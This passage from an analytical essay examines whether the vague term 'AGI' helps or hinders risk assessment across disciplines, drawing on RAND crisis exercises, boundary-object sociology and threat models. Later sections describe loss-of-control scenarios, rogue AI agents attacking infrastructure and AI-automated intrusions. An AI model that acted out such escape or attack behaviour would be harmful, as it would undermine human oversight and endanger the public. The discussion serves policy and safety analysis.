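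The roundtable has clear limits as evidence. It records the opinions of people who accepted an invitation to discuss AGI, and the Future of Life Institute helped to pay for it. The finding is about policymakers, so it is only indirect evidence about scientists from other fields. The participants disagreed about terminology and timelines, but the ambiguity didn't stop them from broadly supporting "no-regrets" measures, which would be useful whatever happens, such as rehearsing for crises and building the government's capacity to test models. These measures are easier to agree on because they don't depend on what AGI is, but anyone deciding how much to spend on each will need to be more specific.

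### How a definition affected advice to a president

RAND has used imaginary crises to examine how definitions affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advise the President of the United States. In the first round, they learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In the next round, a leading American company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI.

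The exercise is part of a larger series. According to Girven of RAND, the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by the time the report on Two Moonshots appeared. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report with the same main title, explains the format. Each session lasts two hours, needs no preparation and has 10 to 16 participants, whom RAND chooses for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. In each of the two rounds, an expert briefs them on the crisis, a facilitator leads the discussion, and notetakers record it. RAND's analysts then compare the notes to find the judgements the decisions depended on.

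In Two Moonshots, the participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the United States had to respond to the development of AGI, which in turn depended on how they defined it. Those who believed that AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response that would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

Smith and colleagues mention two kinds of definition that could produce such a split. Some people define AGI as AI that performs every intellectual task at least as well as a human, while others focus on its ability to reach superhuman levels rapidly. A country that gets there a year late may still catch up under the first definition but may never do so under the second, so an adviser who has the second in mind will see every week of normal procedure as a danger.

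The participants' priorities also influenced their advice. Those who worried less about threats to humanity than about falling behind China recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. The participants also had to judge whether the technical claims were true, including the company's claim to have reached AGI. This is a more urgent form of the lawyer's problem of who decides.

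RAND did not assign definitions at random, and someone who already favours a forceful policy towards China may be attracted to a dramatic definition of AGI. The exercises therefore show that definitions and recommendations were correlated, and the participants' own reasoning makes it plausible that the definitions partly influenced the recommendations.

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario offers a rough comparison. In it, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the participants later learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. Smith and colleagues list seven key issues that the participants needed to settle in the four runs, such as who was behind the attack, which systems they could shut down and how the public would react. The definition of AGI is not among them. The participants knew what the machines had done, so they didn't need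 the label. The two scenarios differ in many other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that the definition matters most when people have nothing more concrete to discuss.

### How the word can shut people out

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that prevent AI researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each trap worse.

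People fall into the "illusion of consensus" when they share a word and assume they also share a goal. The more often companies and newspapers mention AGI, the more familiar it sounds, and the fewer people ask what a speaker means by it. Outside experts are badly placed to notice the problem. A virologist who hears two AI researchers use the term without hesitation may well assume it has a settled technical meaning, like "plasmid" in her own field. AGI is then a counterfeit boundary object, a term that each group understands differently while believing the others understand it the same way.

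Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that terms can be contested. Scholars argue openly about what "privacy" and "fairness" mean, and the argument can help these ideas adapt to new circumstances. Disagreement is dangerous when nobody has noticed it, because developers can exploit it, a practice the researchers call "conceptual arbitrage". Developers decide the details of a system to suit their own goals, and people outside the industry may believe that it achieves something it doesn't.

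Developers run up "generality debt" when they rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it is for. The name comes from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save work now and cause more later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning. A model may be general because it performs many tasks, because developers can train it for any task, or because it copes with data unlike anything in its training, and most papers do not specify which meaning applies. This makes testing difficult, because engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, and nobody can list those conditions for a product that is supposed to work everywhere.

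In a risk assessment, experts from other fields often have to supply the details that an undefined term leaves out. If a hospital wants to know whether a general-purpose model is safe for suggesting drug doses, its pharmacists have to specify the patients, the drugs and the acceptable error rate themselves. By then the developer has already made design choices that the pharmacists might have wanted to influence.

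Such late involvement is part of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "normalized exclusion", the habit of leaving communities and disciplines out of decisions about the goals of AI research. Even projects that include specialists may limit them to narrow contributions and give them no say in the design. Talk of AGI adds to this exclusion in two ways. AI researchers claim to be building a counterpart to human intelligence while often ignoring long debates about intelligence in psychology and cognitive science. And when people in the field say that AGI will replace the experts in some profession, news media often repeat the claim without asking those experts. People who believe a machine will soon know everything a virologist knows may see no point in consulting her, even though she is one of the few people who could check whether it does.

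The other traps concern scientific standards, values and incentives. Vague goals lead to poor experiments because no result can refute an imprecise claim. Researchers may also present a choice of values as purely technical, and money or luck can lead a field to adopt goals with little scientific or social merit. As an example of money's influence, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had developed systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A lawyer would find that figure far easier to apply than the wording of OpenAI's charter, but it would be of no use to a biosecurity specialist.

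The paper's remedies are more specific language, a variety of goals instead of one, and wider participation in choosing them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better. They concede that careful work, such as the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues, avoids some of the traps, but they reject this option, partly because the hype around the word persists however well researchers define it, and partly because a single unifying goal conflicts with pursuing many. These are reasons for AI researchers to choose other goals, and they are much weaker objections when a risk assessor only needs a definition that works for one assessment.

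### Learning to speak the language

Outsiders can learn about AI. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish "contributory expertise", the ability to do a field's work, from "interactional expertise", the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners over a long period.

Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, tested the idea on himself. He and a physicist from the field answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine researchers tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven could not decide, and the other two mistook Collins's answers for the physicist's.

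This helps risk assessment, because a biosecurity specialist who can't train a model may only need enough interactional expertise to question the people who can. But learning a language this way requires a community that uses its words consistently. Physicists will notice if a visitor misuses "interferometer", but most AI researchers would find it much harder to catch a visitor misusing "AGI", because almost any use of the word matches somebody's definition. An outsider could attend AI conferences for a year and come to sound like an insider on AGI without learning anything that would improve a risk estimate. Studying how a laboratory tests its models would be more useful.

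Communication can also fail because insiders do not understand outsiders. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive fallout settled on hill farms in Cumbria, in northern England. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that government scientists gave advice that ignored what the farmers knew about their land and how their sheep grazed. In Collins and Evans's reading, the farmers had contributory expertise, but the scientists lacked the interactional expertise to use it.

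### Other reasons why outsiders are missing

The Cumbrian farmers' knowledge went to waste even though no vague term was involved, and experts from other fields face several obstacles in AI that a better definition would not remove.

Secrecy is one obstacle for experts outside the AI companies. At the roundtable, panellists wanted secure channels for companies to report incidents and worrying behaviour to the government. Participants in Robot Insurgency noted that AI talent is concentrated in the private sector, so the government might need the laboratories' help even to analyse an attack. Limited access to the models is a related problem. Active Site's trial included models without their biosecurity safeguards, whereas a biologist who tests a public model may learn only how well its safeguards work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that few researchers outside the large companies can afford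 the computing power for advanced AI research. That would remain true whatever the companies called their goal.

Even when a question is precise, experts can get it wrong by underestimating how quickly AI is improving. Most of the experts in the epidemic study did not expect AI to match the top virology team on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, although they knew exactly which test the question referred to. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with the organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's model o3 had already matched the team by April 2025.

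Outside experts may also be unfamiliar with AI risk assessors' methods. Parry and colleagues found that virologists made the least accurate forecasts of the laboratory trial, although they knew the most about the work. Forecasting experience may matter more than laboratory knowledge, but with only 17 virologists, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Biology also has unsettled terms. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 pilot study with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory, notes that there is no commonly agreed way to classify AI risks in biology.

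The boundaries of the AI safety field also affect who counts as an expert and who takes part in political discussions, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*. Many AI safety researchers would probably agree that their field covers all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but in practice they often treat research on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal and concentrate on catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to follow the broad definition. If they are right about current practice, a specialist in discrimination law may be missing from an AI safety panel because of what the organisers mean by "safety", regardless of how the organisers define AGI.

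Dozens of biologists and economists did answer difficult questions in the surveys. This suggests that specialists can contribute when someone describes the system to them. The surveys don't show how much the description helped, because they had no comparison group that was told only "AGI".

Parry and colleagues' survey does show that evidence can bring people's estimates closer together when the definitions stay the same. When they questioned the forecasters again three months later, 65 of the original 77 replied. By then the forecasters had seen the trial results and one another's predictions. The definition of an outbreak had not changed, and their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak fell within a noticeably narrower range.

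The roundtable and the exercises cannot separate these causes, because their participants faced a vague term, secretive companies and rapid progress all at once. An experiment could separate at least some of them. Researchers could tell half of the biosecurity specialists in a study only that a company has built "AGI" and give the other half a list of what the system can do. Within each half, some would work from public documents, while others could use the model and read the company's test records. If the list alone made the specialists' estimates more consistent, the vague term would explain much of their disagreement. If only access to the model and records helped, replacing the term would achieve little until companies provided that access.

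## Can a loosely defined term help disciplines work together?

About 80 people attended the roundtable on AGI in the US Capitol, and they supported several measures without agreeing on what the term meant. A stricter term might have drawn fewer people. Sociologists of science have long studied how people cooperate without a shared definition, and their best-known case is a natural history museum in California.

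### Collectors, trappers and a theorist of evolution

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian sugar and shipping fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley in 1908. She wanted a record of California's wildlife before farms and towns replaced it, and she paid for the building, the staff and the expeditions. Her director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to demonstrate his theory that changes in the environment drive natural selection, and for that he needed detailed data, collected over decades, on which animals lived where.

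*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes the other groups the museum relied on. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and hoped science would give their conservation work more authority. University administrators wanted money and prestige. Many trappers sold animals for cash and cared little about science or conservation. Alexander complained that she could hardly persuade them to stop killing animals with a blow to the head, which broke the skulls.

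Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to standard methods and to what they call boundary objects. Grinnell, who set the methods, told collectors how to preserve an animal, what to record about where they caught it, and even to take care with their punctuation. His instructions didn't explain the reasons for collecting, so collectors could follow them without learning any theory of evolution.

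A boundary object is something that several groups recognise but use for different purposes. It is "weakly structured in common use", and each group makes it more precise for its own work. California was one for the museum, where everyone accepted the state's outline as the limit of the project. Within that outline, the collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed "life zones", an ecological concept, and neither group had to adopt the other's map.

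Star and Griesemer distinguish four types, and say that there may be more:

| Type | What it is | Example at the museum | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | An indexed collection from which each group takes what it needs | The stored specimens | Groups that study different units |
| Ideal type | A simplified description that fits no single case exactly | The species | Groups that work at different levels of abstraction |
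| Coincident boundaries | One outline with different contents | The state of California | Groups with different goals |
| Standardised form | A fixed way of recording information | The form that collectors filled in for each animal | Groups that work far apart |

The term "AGI" most resembles an ideal type, which can be fairly vague and still serve all parties as a "good enough" road map. But the museum's staff could also check a species name against a drawer of labelled specimens, and no such collection exists for AGI.

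The study covers only one museum, and Star and Griesemer call their discussion suggestive. The archives also contain much more about Grinnell and Alexander than about the trappers, who might have described the cooperation less warmly. Star and Griesemer acknowledge that groups sometimes settle their differences by coercion or silencing one side.

### Why flexible meaning is not enough

Other researchers soon applied the idea of a boundary object to almost anything that people understand in different ways. Susan Leigh Star's question was narrower. She explained in *some thoughts on boundary objects* (1997) that she had wanted to know how people cooperate over time when they share an object but define and use it differently. In a 2010 article, she listed three components of a boundary object: flexible interpretation, the needs and arrangements of the shared work, and movement back and forth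 between the loose version of the object and the tailored ones. Much of the literature had concentrated on flexible interpretation.

One of Star's examples of a boundary object is the American flag. Stoytcheva explains in *The American flag in context* that Star thought researchers should study the networks of people whose work the flag connects, and saw little interest in the mere fact that people interpret it differently. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects* suggests that boundary objects may be hard to design because designers concentrate on the object and neglect the processes that produce it. If so, inventing a flexible word will not make biologists and AI researchers cooperate unless they also have work to do together.

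Star also warned that the arrangement may not last. In a passage that Samuel Moore quotes on his blog, she writes that administrators and regulators often try to make the loose and precise versions equivalent. At the museum, this would have meant requiring every camper to use the biologists' life zones, and some of the amateurs might well not have taken part.

In 1997, the historian Peter Galison compared physicists from different traditions, who worked with one another and with engineers on particle detectors and radar, to peoples who trade without sharing a language. Two groups can agree on the rules of exchange while disagreeing completely about what the goods mean. If they keep trading, they develop a pidgin, a simplified common language that may grow into a full one. In radar research, for example, physicists and engineers both used the idea of "equivalent circuits", which the physicists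 expressed in the symbols of field theory and the engineers treated as an extension of their radio equipment.

Galison called such a meeting place a trading zone. It requires more contact than the museum did, because the groups have to work out a common language together. Without one, mistakes can go unnoticed. During the development of MRI scanners, surgeons at one point saw a lesion that an engineer would have recognised as an artefact of how they were using the machine. It took someone who knew both physics and surgery to find the problem.

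### Resilience, a word that travelled

The ecologist C. S. Holling brought the word "resilience" into ecology in 1973 to describe how much disturbance an ecosystem can absorb without turning into a different kind of system. The word then spread to economics, resource management and sustainability research. By 2007, Fridolin Brand and Kurt Jax had surveyed the literature and found ten categories of meaning.

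Some of the later definitions of resilience are precise, and *Is conceptual vagueness an asset?* (Strunz, 2011) compares three of them. One measures how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. Another, from a study of salty soils in south-east Australia, measures how far the groundwater is from the critical level. The third counts a system as resilient to a particular disturbance if it stays within the range of conditions from which it returns to its old state, and as not resilient otherwise. Suppose fertiliser pollutes two lakes, and one recovers in a year and the other in ten. The first lake is more resilient by the first definition, but both are equally resilient by the third. Under a distance measure like the second, the slower lake could be the more resilient one if it could take much more fertiliser before changing permanently.

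"Resilience thinking", a broad outlook on nature and society, is at the other extreme. Strunz finds that its main concepts overlap and that it mixes description with approval. In Holling's sense, a polluted lake that stays murky despite every attempt to clean it is highly resilient, but few people who promote resilience would want this kind.

In the part of their article that *Community Resilience to Climate Change* reprints, Brand and Jax recommend using two concepts of resilience. Ecologists, who need to measure resilience and apply it, would use a clear, descriptive concept. A deliberately vague one would serve as a boundary object for work across disciplines and between science and practice. Brand and Jax also propose separate names, "ecological resilience" and "social-ecological resilience", so that readers can tell which concept a writer means.

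In reply, Strunz argues that there is a trade-off between precision and vagueness, with no single best balance. Vague concepts can encourage new ideas and help people from different disciplines talk to each other, while precise ones can be tested and make it clearer where they stop applying. Strunz wants researchers to choose a balance for each purpose and justify it. For resilience thinking, this would mean organising the concepts better and separating description from value judgements.

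Henrik Thorén was more doubtful that the loose concept connects disciplines at all. He argued in 2014 that many definitions of resilience are so abstract that they apply almost anywhere, and so rarely create a substantial link between fields (summarised in Thorén and Persson, 2015, in *Resilience*). A psychologist and an ecologist can both say they study recovery from disturbance and still have no reason to read each other's data.

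Even the words for describing loose terms are easily confused. Thorén and Persson report that Strunz calls resilience "polysemous", in the sense that its meanings are difficult to disentangle. But in the 2011 paper, Strunz calls a term "polysemous" if its meanings can be separated and "vague" if they are difficult to separate.

Thorén and Persson add that disciplines can use similar words for different purposes. An *ostensive* definition points to something in the world so that people can investigate it. "Large, striped cats that live in India" helps people find tigers, and zoologists can revise it when they find tigers in Siberia. A *stipulative* definition fixes what a word means, so no discovery could prove it wrong. For example, engineers define an engine as a device that converts one form of energy into another. Thorén and Persson argue that psychologists tend to define resilience ostensively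 and ecologists often define it stipulatively. Fields with ostensive definitions can work together if they point to the same phenomenon, even when their wording differs. Fields with stipulative definitions need to share the definition itself.

### Climate sensitivity, a number with several uses

In climate science, the term "climate sensitivity" did create a lasting link. It means the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Lahn recounts in *Boundary Objects* that modellers first used it to compare their models, by doubling the carbon dioxide in each and noting the change in temperature. Early assessment reports then used the results to tell policymakers how much warming to expect, giving a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) presented this range to governments at the first UN climate conference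 in Berlin in 1995.

A disagreement about climate sensitivity translates directly into a disagreement about warming. As a rough approximation:

eventual warming = S × log₂(C/C₀)

S is the sensitivity, C₀ the original concentration of carbon dioxide and C the new one. If the concentration rises by half, from 280 to 420 parts per million, a sensitivity of 1.5 °C gives about 0.9 °C of warming from carbon dioxide, and a sensitivity of 4.5 °C gives about 2.6 °C. Two scientists can disagree about S and still know exactly what they disagree about, and new evidence can narrow their disagreement. By 2020, scientists who combined evidence from climate processes, historical records and the distant past had narrowed the 66% probability range to 2.6–3.9 °C.

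Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues called climate sensitivity an "anchoring device" in 1998, because it held modellers, other scientists and policymakers together. The official range had stayed the same for about two decades while the science behind it changed a great deal, and scientists had kept the numbers by adjusting what the range meant. Policymakers came to see climate sensitivity, a tool for comparing models, as a measurable property of the planet. This created a demand for better estimates, and scientists began to study it as a real property too. So the definition left some flexibility but limited how far the meanings could diverge.

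People can also overlook the choice behind a number. The IPCC published "global warming potentials" to compare greenhouse gases by converting each into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. A tonne of methane counts as roughly 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years but fewer than 30 over a century. The scientists offered three time periods for discussion, but policymakers soon treated the conversion as a plain fact about the climate and used it to set emission limits and trade carbon credits.

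Precise figures do not guarantee cooperation either. In 2007, the IPCC published a box of figures showing how much developed countries would have to cut emissions to keep warming below 2 °C. Negotiators in Bali adopted it as a common reference, and it became known as the Bali Box. The researchers who produced it later calculated cuts for developing countries too. Critics then called the figures unfair, and the box lost its authority. The dispute was about who should bear the burden, which a more exact calculation could not have settled.

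### Counterfeit boundary objects

At the museum, different readings of the same object did little harm. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, September 2026) describes a harmful version, called a counterfeit boundary object, in which groups read a term in incompatible ways but each believes the others read it as they do. With a genuine boundary object, according to the paper, people know that their readings differ.

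The paper discusses psychological words in rules for AI agents, such as "memory", "values" and "trust", but does not discuss AGI. One of its examples is "learning". Training changes a model, so it is reasonable to say that the model learned something. Someone may then say that a deployed agent is learning from its conversations, although its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are now fixed. A manager who hears this may expect the agent to become more trustworthy with experience, like a new employee. The manager would then be transferring an assumption from psychology to a setting where it is false. Lasser-Chere and colleagues regard this transfer as the main difference from Galison's trading zones, where each group develops its own meaning for a shared word.

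Their paper is a conceptual analysis and includes no experiment showing that different words would lead to different decisions. It also requires people to know about their differences, which the 1989 definition does not. A collector did not need to know what Grinnell would do with a gopher, because the form ensured that Grinnell got the facts he needed. Hidden differences become dangerous when people draw conclusions from the word alone, without anything like the form to catch the error.

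"AGI" partly fits the description. "General intelligence" comes from psychology, and an outside expert who hears the phrase may assume that a machine's abilities are correlated as a person's are, and expect a system that is brilliant at mathematics to count the mugs in a picture easily. Other meanings of AGI, such as the one based on economic value, come from the AI industry and have little to do with psychology. Whether the term is counterfeit therefore depends on who is using it. AI researchers who have argued about definitions for years know that they use the term differently, but a virologist at her first meeting probably does not know that its meaning varies.

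### Testing "AGI" against the other cases

Taken together, these cases suggest four tests for a loose term. The answers below are rough judgements.

| Test | California at the museum | Resilience | Climate sensitivity | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a common core? | Yes, the outline of the state | Yes, but very abstract | Yes, warming per doubling of carbon dioxide | Partly |
| Do groups have precise versions of their own? | Yes | Some do | Yes | AI researchers do; most other fields don't |
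| Do people know that the versions differ? | They hardly needed to | Specialists do | Not always | Often not |
| Does shared work depend on the term? | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | For research and meetings, yes; for most of risk assessment, no |

Definitions of AGI share a common core, a range of abilities about as broad as a person's. This core excludes a pocket calculator but doesn't settle whether AGI must be capable of physical work, have superhuman skill or be conscious. The maps of California had different contents inside the same border, whereas definitions of AGI differ on which systems fall inside the border.

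Thorén and Persson's distinction helps explain one of the more bitter arguments about the core. When a system passes a test for AGI and researchers respond with a harder one, critics accuse them of moving the goalposts. The accusation is fair if the test was a stipulative definition, because then AGI meant only passing it. If the test only pointed to human-like learning, researchers may revise it, as zoologists would revise "lives in India". The organisers of ARC-AGI used their test the second way and said so in advance. Confusion is likely when some people treat a test as a pointer and others treat it as the definition.

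Precise local versions of AGI, such as the ten-domain profile or the LEAP panel's standard for non-physical work, exist mainly within AI research and forecasting. Biosecurity specialists have no version of their own. They have "uplift", which serves them better but does not help them understand what an AI researcher means by AGI. Without local versions, disciplines cannot move between loose and precise meanings in the way Star described.

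It is harder to say how often people are aware of their differences. Researchers publish competing definitions and criticise them openly. At the roundtable and in RAND's exercise about China, however, the shared word could easily make people think they agreed when they didn't. Neither had anything that worked like Grinnell's form, which collected the same facts whatever people believed.

The term "AGI" helps bring people together, but most of the work of assessing a risk starts afterwards. Without the term, Goertzel and his colleagues would have had no name for their conferences and journal, and the community might never have formed. The roundtable would have needed another title and might have drawn fewer people. But the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the economists' forecasts and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's cyber capabilities could all have gone ahead without it.

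### Driving to the Bay Area

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave what may be the best defence of the loose term. He compared AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a drive. The Bay Area covers many cities and has no exact border, but its name is enough to give a distant driver a clear direction, and only becomes too vague to navigate by when the driver gets close.

The comparison works well for geography. A driver leaving New York has nearly 3,000 miles to go, and San Francisco and San Jose are only about 50 miles apart. "The Bay Area" is a meaningful destination even though its edges are unclear. The passengers can sensibly set out before they agree on a city, though they will need an address once they arrive.

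"AGI" was a useful term in 2002 even though it was loosely defined. It pointed researchers toward breadth when most of the field was building systems for single tasks, and they did not need to know whether the final machine should be able to make coffee. The term has become more troublesome as AI has improved, because people need a more precise definition as they get closer to the goal. By Brockman's own account, AGI may be no more than one model away from Astra.

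The defence assumes that the possible definitions of AGI are close together compared with how far we are from meeting them, which is doubtful. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave dates 69 years apart for the automation of every task and the automation of every occupation. The wording of the questions may explain some of that gap, but a machine that does office work and one that can also wire a house may still arrive many years apart. A very uneven system might meet one definition early and remain far from meeting another.

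A risk assessor's job also differs from the driver's. It is closer to the position of people who live along the road, who need to know when the car will pass their town more than where it will end up. A system could help someone make a pathogen long before meeting any definition of AGI, or it could meet several definitions and still be useless in a laboratory. Irving's comparison is a good reason to use the term for long-range planning, such as deciding whether a government needs people who can test advanced models, but a much weaker reason to use it to choose the tests.

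### Who gains from the vagueness?

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the vagueness of "AGI" mainly serves companies and investors. The paper defines "deep hype" as a long-lasting promise to transform civilisation that nobody can check now, because both the technology and its date remain uncertain. On this account, the lack of an agreed definition harms research but helps the people raising money, because it lets them promise almost anything.

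The argument is that investors with different hopes can all support a goal vague enough to include them, and that when one promise fails, the company can move to another under the same name. A company selling a narrowly defined product such as insulin can't do this, because people can see whether the product works. Because the dates are also unclear, companies can describe AGI as close when they want investment or light regulation, and as distant when someone asks for results. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that warnings of catastrophe can serve the same interests as promises of abundance, because they present the companies' leaders as the natural guardians of a dangerous technology.

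Some events since then fit this account. Huang first dismissed the AGI milestone and later announced it, and Brockman described AGI as a "spiritual concept". Claims like these attract attention and are almost impossible to refute.

Still, the paper relies on public statements and documents, which can show who might benefit from vagueness but not whether anyone maintains it on purpose. It does not compare companies with vague goals to companies with precise ones, so it cannot show that vagueness brings in more money. Its history of the term is also shaky, since it credits "AGI" to a 2007 book by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, although Gubrud had used it ten years earlier. The researchers who adopted the term in 2002 had little money to protect. The paper also treats AGI as almost entirely speculative, a view that is much harder to defend after the models of 2026. But its argument about vagueness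 does not depend on AGI being impossible, because a company can benefit from an unclear goal while making real progress towards it.

The reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft is more informative than the speeches because it suggests that the companies could define AGI precisely when their own money depended on it. They reportedly chose a threshold of $100 billion in profits. A loose public term with a precise private version has the same structure as a boundary object, which is not a problem in itself. But Grinnell gave his instructions to the collectors who needed them, while the public learned of the $100 billion figure from the press.

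## Which definitions support a shared threat model?

People affected by progress toward AGI need to know what systems are coming and what those systems could do. Risk assessors set out this information in a threat model, an explicit account of who or what causes a harm, with which capability and access, by which steps, and with what result. Experts from several fields can share a threat model because each can check a different part of it. For example, a virologist can check whether a laboratory step is as hard as the others assume, and an economist can estimate the damage.

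A definition of AGI helps if knowing that a system meets it lets assessors fill in some details of a threat model. The definition can't identify who will misuse the system, but it is enough if it narrows down the capability and changes the estimated risk. Finding out whether a system is AGI reveals little about a particular harm if a system could meet the definition without making that harm much more likely, and a system could also make it much more likely without meeting the definition.

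### Four harms with different causes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI could lead to biological misuse, cyberattack, loss of control and mass job loss. Governments commissioned the review after a 2023 summit on AI safety, and it covers evidence published before December 2025.

In biological misuse, a person with harmful intentions uses AI to complete steps they could not manage alone. Assessors need to know how much AI helps at each step, whether safeguards block the requests, and whether the person can obtain materials and a laboratory. Specialists still disagree about whether AI mainly helps trained people work faster or enables untrained people to become attackers.

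The system doesn't have to be general to pose a threat either. Hardly any definition of AGI would cover a program that only designs proteins, but such a program could be misused. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 AI tools for biology, which found that only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those (about one in seven of the best-performing tools) were fully open source.

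In a cyberattack, attackers choose a target, find a weakness, write code to exploit it, keep their access and steal or destroy something. AI can be excellent at one of these stages and useless at the next, so assessors need to know which stages it can do and whether a person has to step in between them. In 2025, one AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest at high-school level but solved nothing in a professional one. In November of that year, an AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of an intrusion and left only the critical decisions to people. Such figures quickly become outdated, as GPT-6 Astra's "critical" cybersecurity rating shows, but assessors still have to ask about stages and supervision.

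In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues break this risk down into three factors: the system must be capable of undermining control, tend to use that capability, and run in an environment that gives it the opportunity. Testing only the model's capabilities misses the other two factors. The environment includes the importance of the connected systems, the channels the AI can use and the actions it has permission to take. A model that answers customers' questions about parcels has far fewer opportunities than the same model with permission to rent cloud computers and run code on them.

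Employers can cause mass job loss by using systems that work as intended, with no attacker or malfunction involved. The size of the loss depends on price, the speed of adoption and demand. For example, when ten translators become twice as productive, employers still need all ten if demand for translations doubles, but only five if it stays the same.

AI capability alone is a poor predictor of unemployment. By one estimate, AI could affect the work in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, yet studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between this exposure and overall employment. Other studies, however, found that employment fell among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations.

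### The definitions against the harms

The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each family of definitions would help with each harm.

| Definition | Biological misuse | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Mass job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Poor: an average over all environments hides a single laboratory skill | Poor, for the same reason | Partial: measures success in pursuing goals, but not which goals or with what access | Poor: no occupations or prices |
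| Learning efficiency | Poor: an attacker may need help with known methods, not new ones | Partial: suggests how well a system copes with unfamiliar defences | Partial: suggests whether it can get round new obstacles | Poor: leaves out the cost of the work |
| Levels of AGI | Poor: a system can pass on "most" tasks without any virology | Partial: the autonomy scale shows whether a person has to run the attack | Partial: covers autonomy, but not what the system tends to do | Partial: compares systems with skilled adults, but leaves out price and physical work |
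| Ten-domain profile | Poor: tests an educated adult's knowledge, not a specialist's | Poor: no hacking tasks | Partial: includes planning and memory, but not access | Poor: Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score does not directly predict automation |
| Paid work | Poor: help with pathogens is a tiny share of paid work | Partial: hacking draws on skills that software companies pay for | Partial: only if the definition requires autonomy | Good: covers the tasks and, in HLMI, the price, though not adoption |
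| Transformative AI | Poor: the harm could come first | Poor, for the same reason | Poor, for the same reason | Partial: work would probably change, but the term leaves open whose |
| Automation of AI research | Poor: no biology | Partial: AI research needs strong programming | Good for one route, in which AI improves faster than people can supervise it | Poor: directly concerns only one occupation |

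None of the definitions is a good guide to more than one harm, and none to biological misuse. A system that gives expert help with viruses could meet none of them, while one that does all routine office work might meet OpenAI's definition but hardly change the risk of an epidemic.

Combining the definitions wouldn't solve the problem. Some of the harms could occur before any system qualified as AGI if it had to meet every definition, and if meeting one were enough, assessors would still need to ask which one it had met.

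### Naming the capabilities instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that policy should depend on specific dangerous capabilities, not on whether a system has crossed an AGI threshold. It names three: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. Its main reason is that AI's abilities develop unevenly. A system may threaten national security before it can fold clothes or drive a car, so a government that waits for a machine with every human ability could wait too long.

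Specialists can examine how each capability could lead to harm. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that a similar group with an expert virologist's guidance could do far worse. Among other safeguards, they propose checking users' identity and research needs before giving them access to the most sensitive biological help. For cyberattacks, they point to power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave known weaknesses unrepaired for years because the systems have to keep running.

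Their example of automated research is an AI that does world-class work at 100 times human speed and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and the safeguards for the first generation of systems might fail on later ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a claim about such a process must specify where people are involved and how much. A threat model needs this detail because people might be able to stop the process wherever they still take part in it.

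The three capabilities do not cover mass job loss. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss that separately, and they reserve the term "superintelligence" for systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". That term also has borderline cases, because they do not specify how much more capable "vastly" means.

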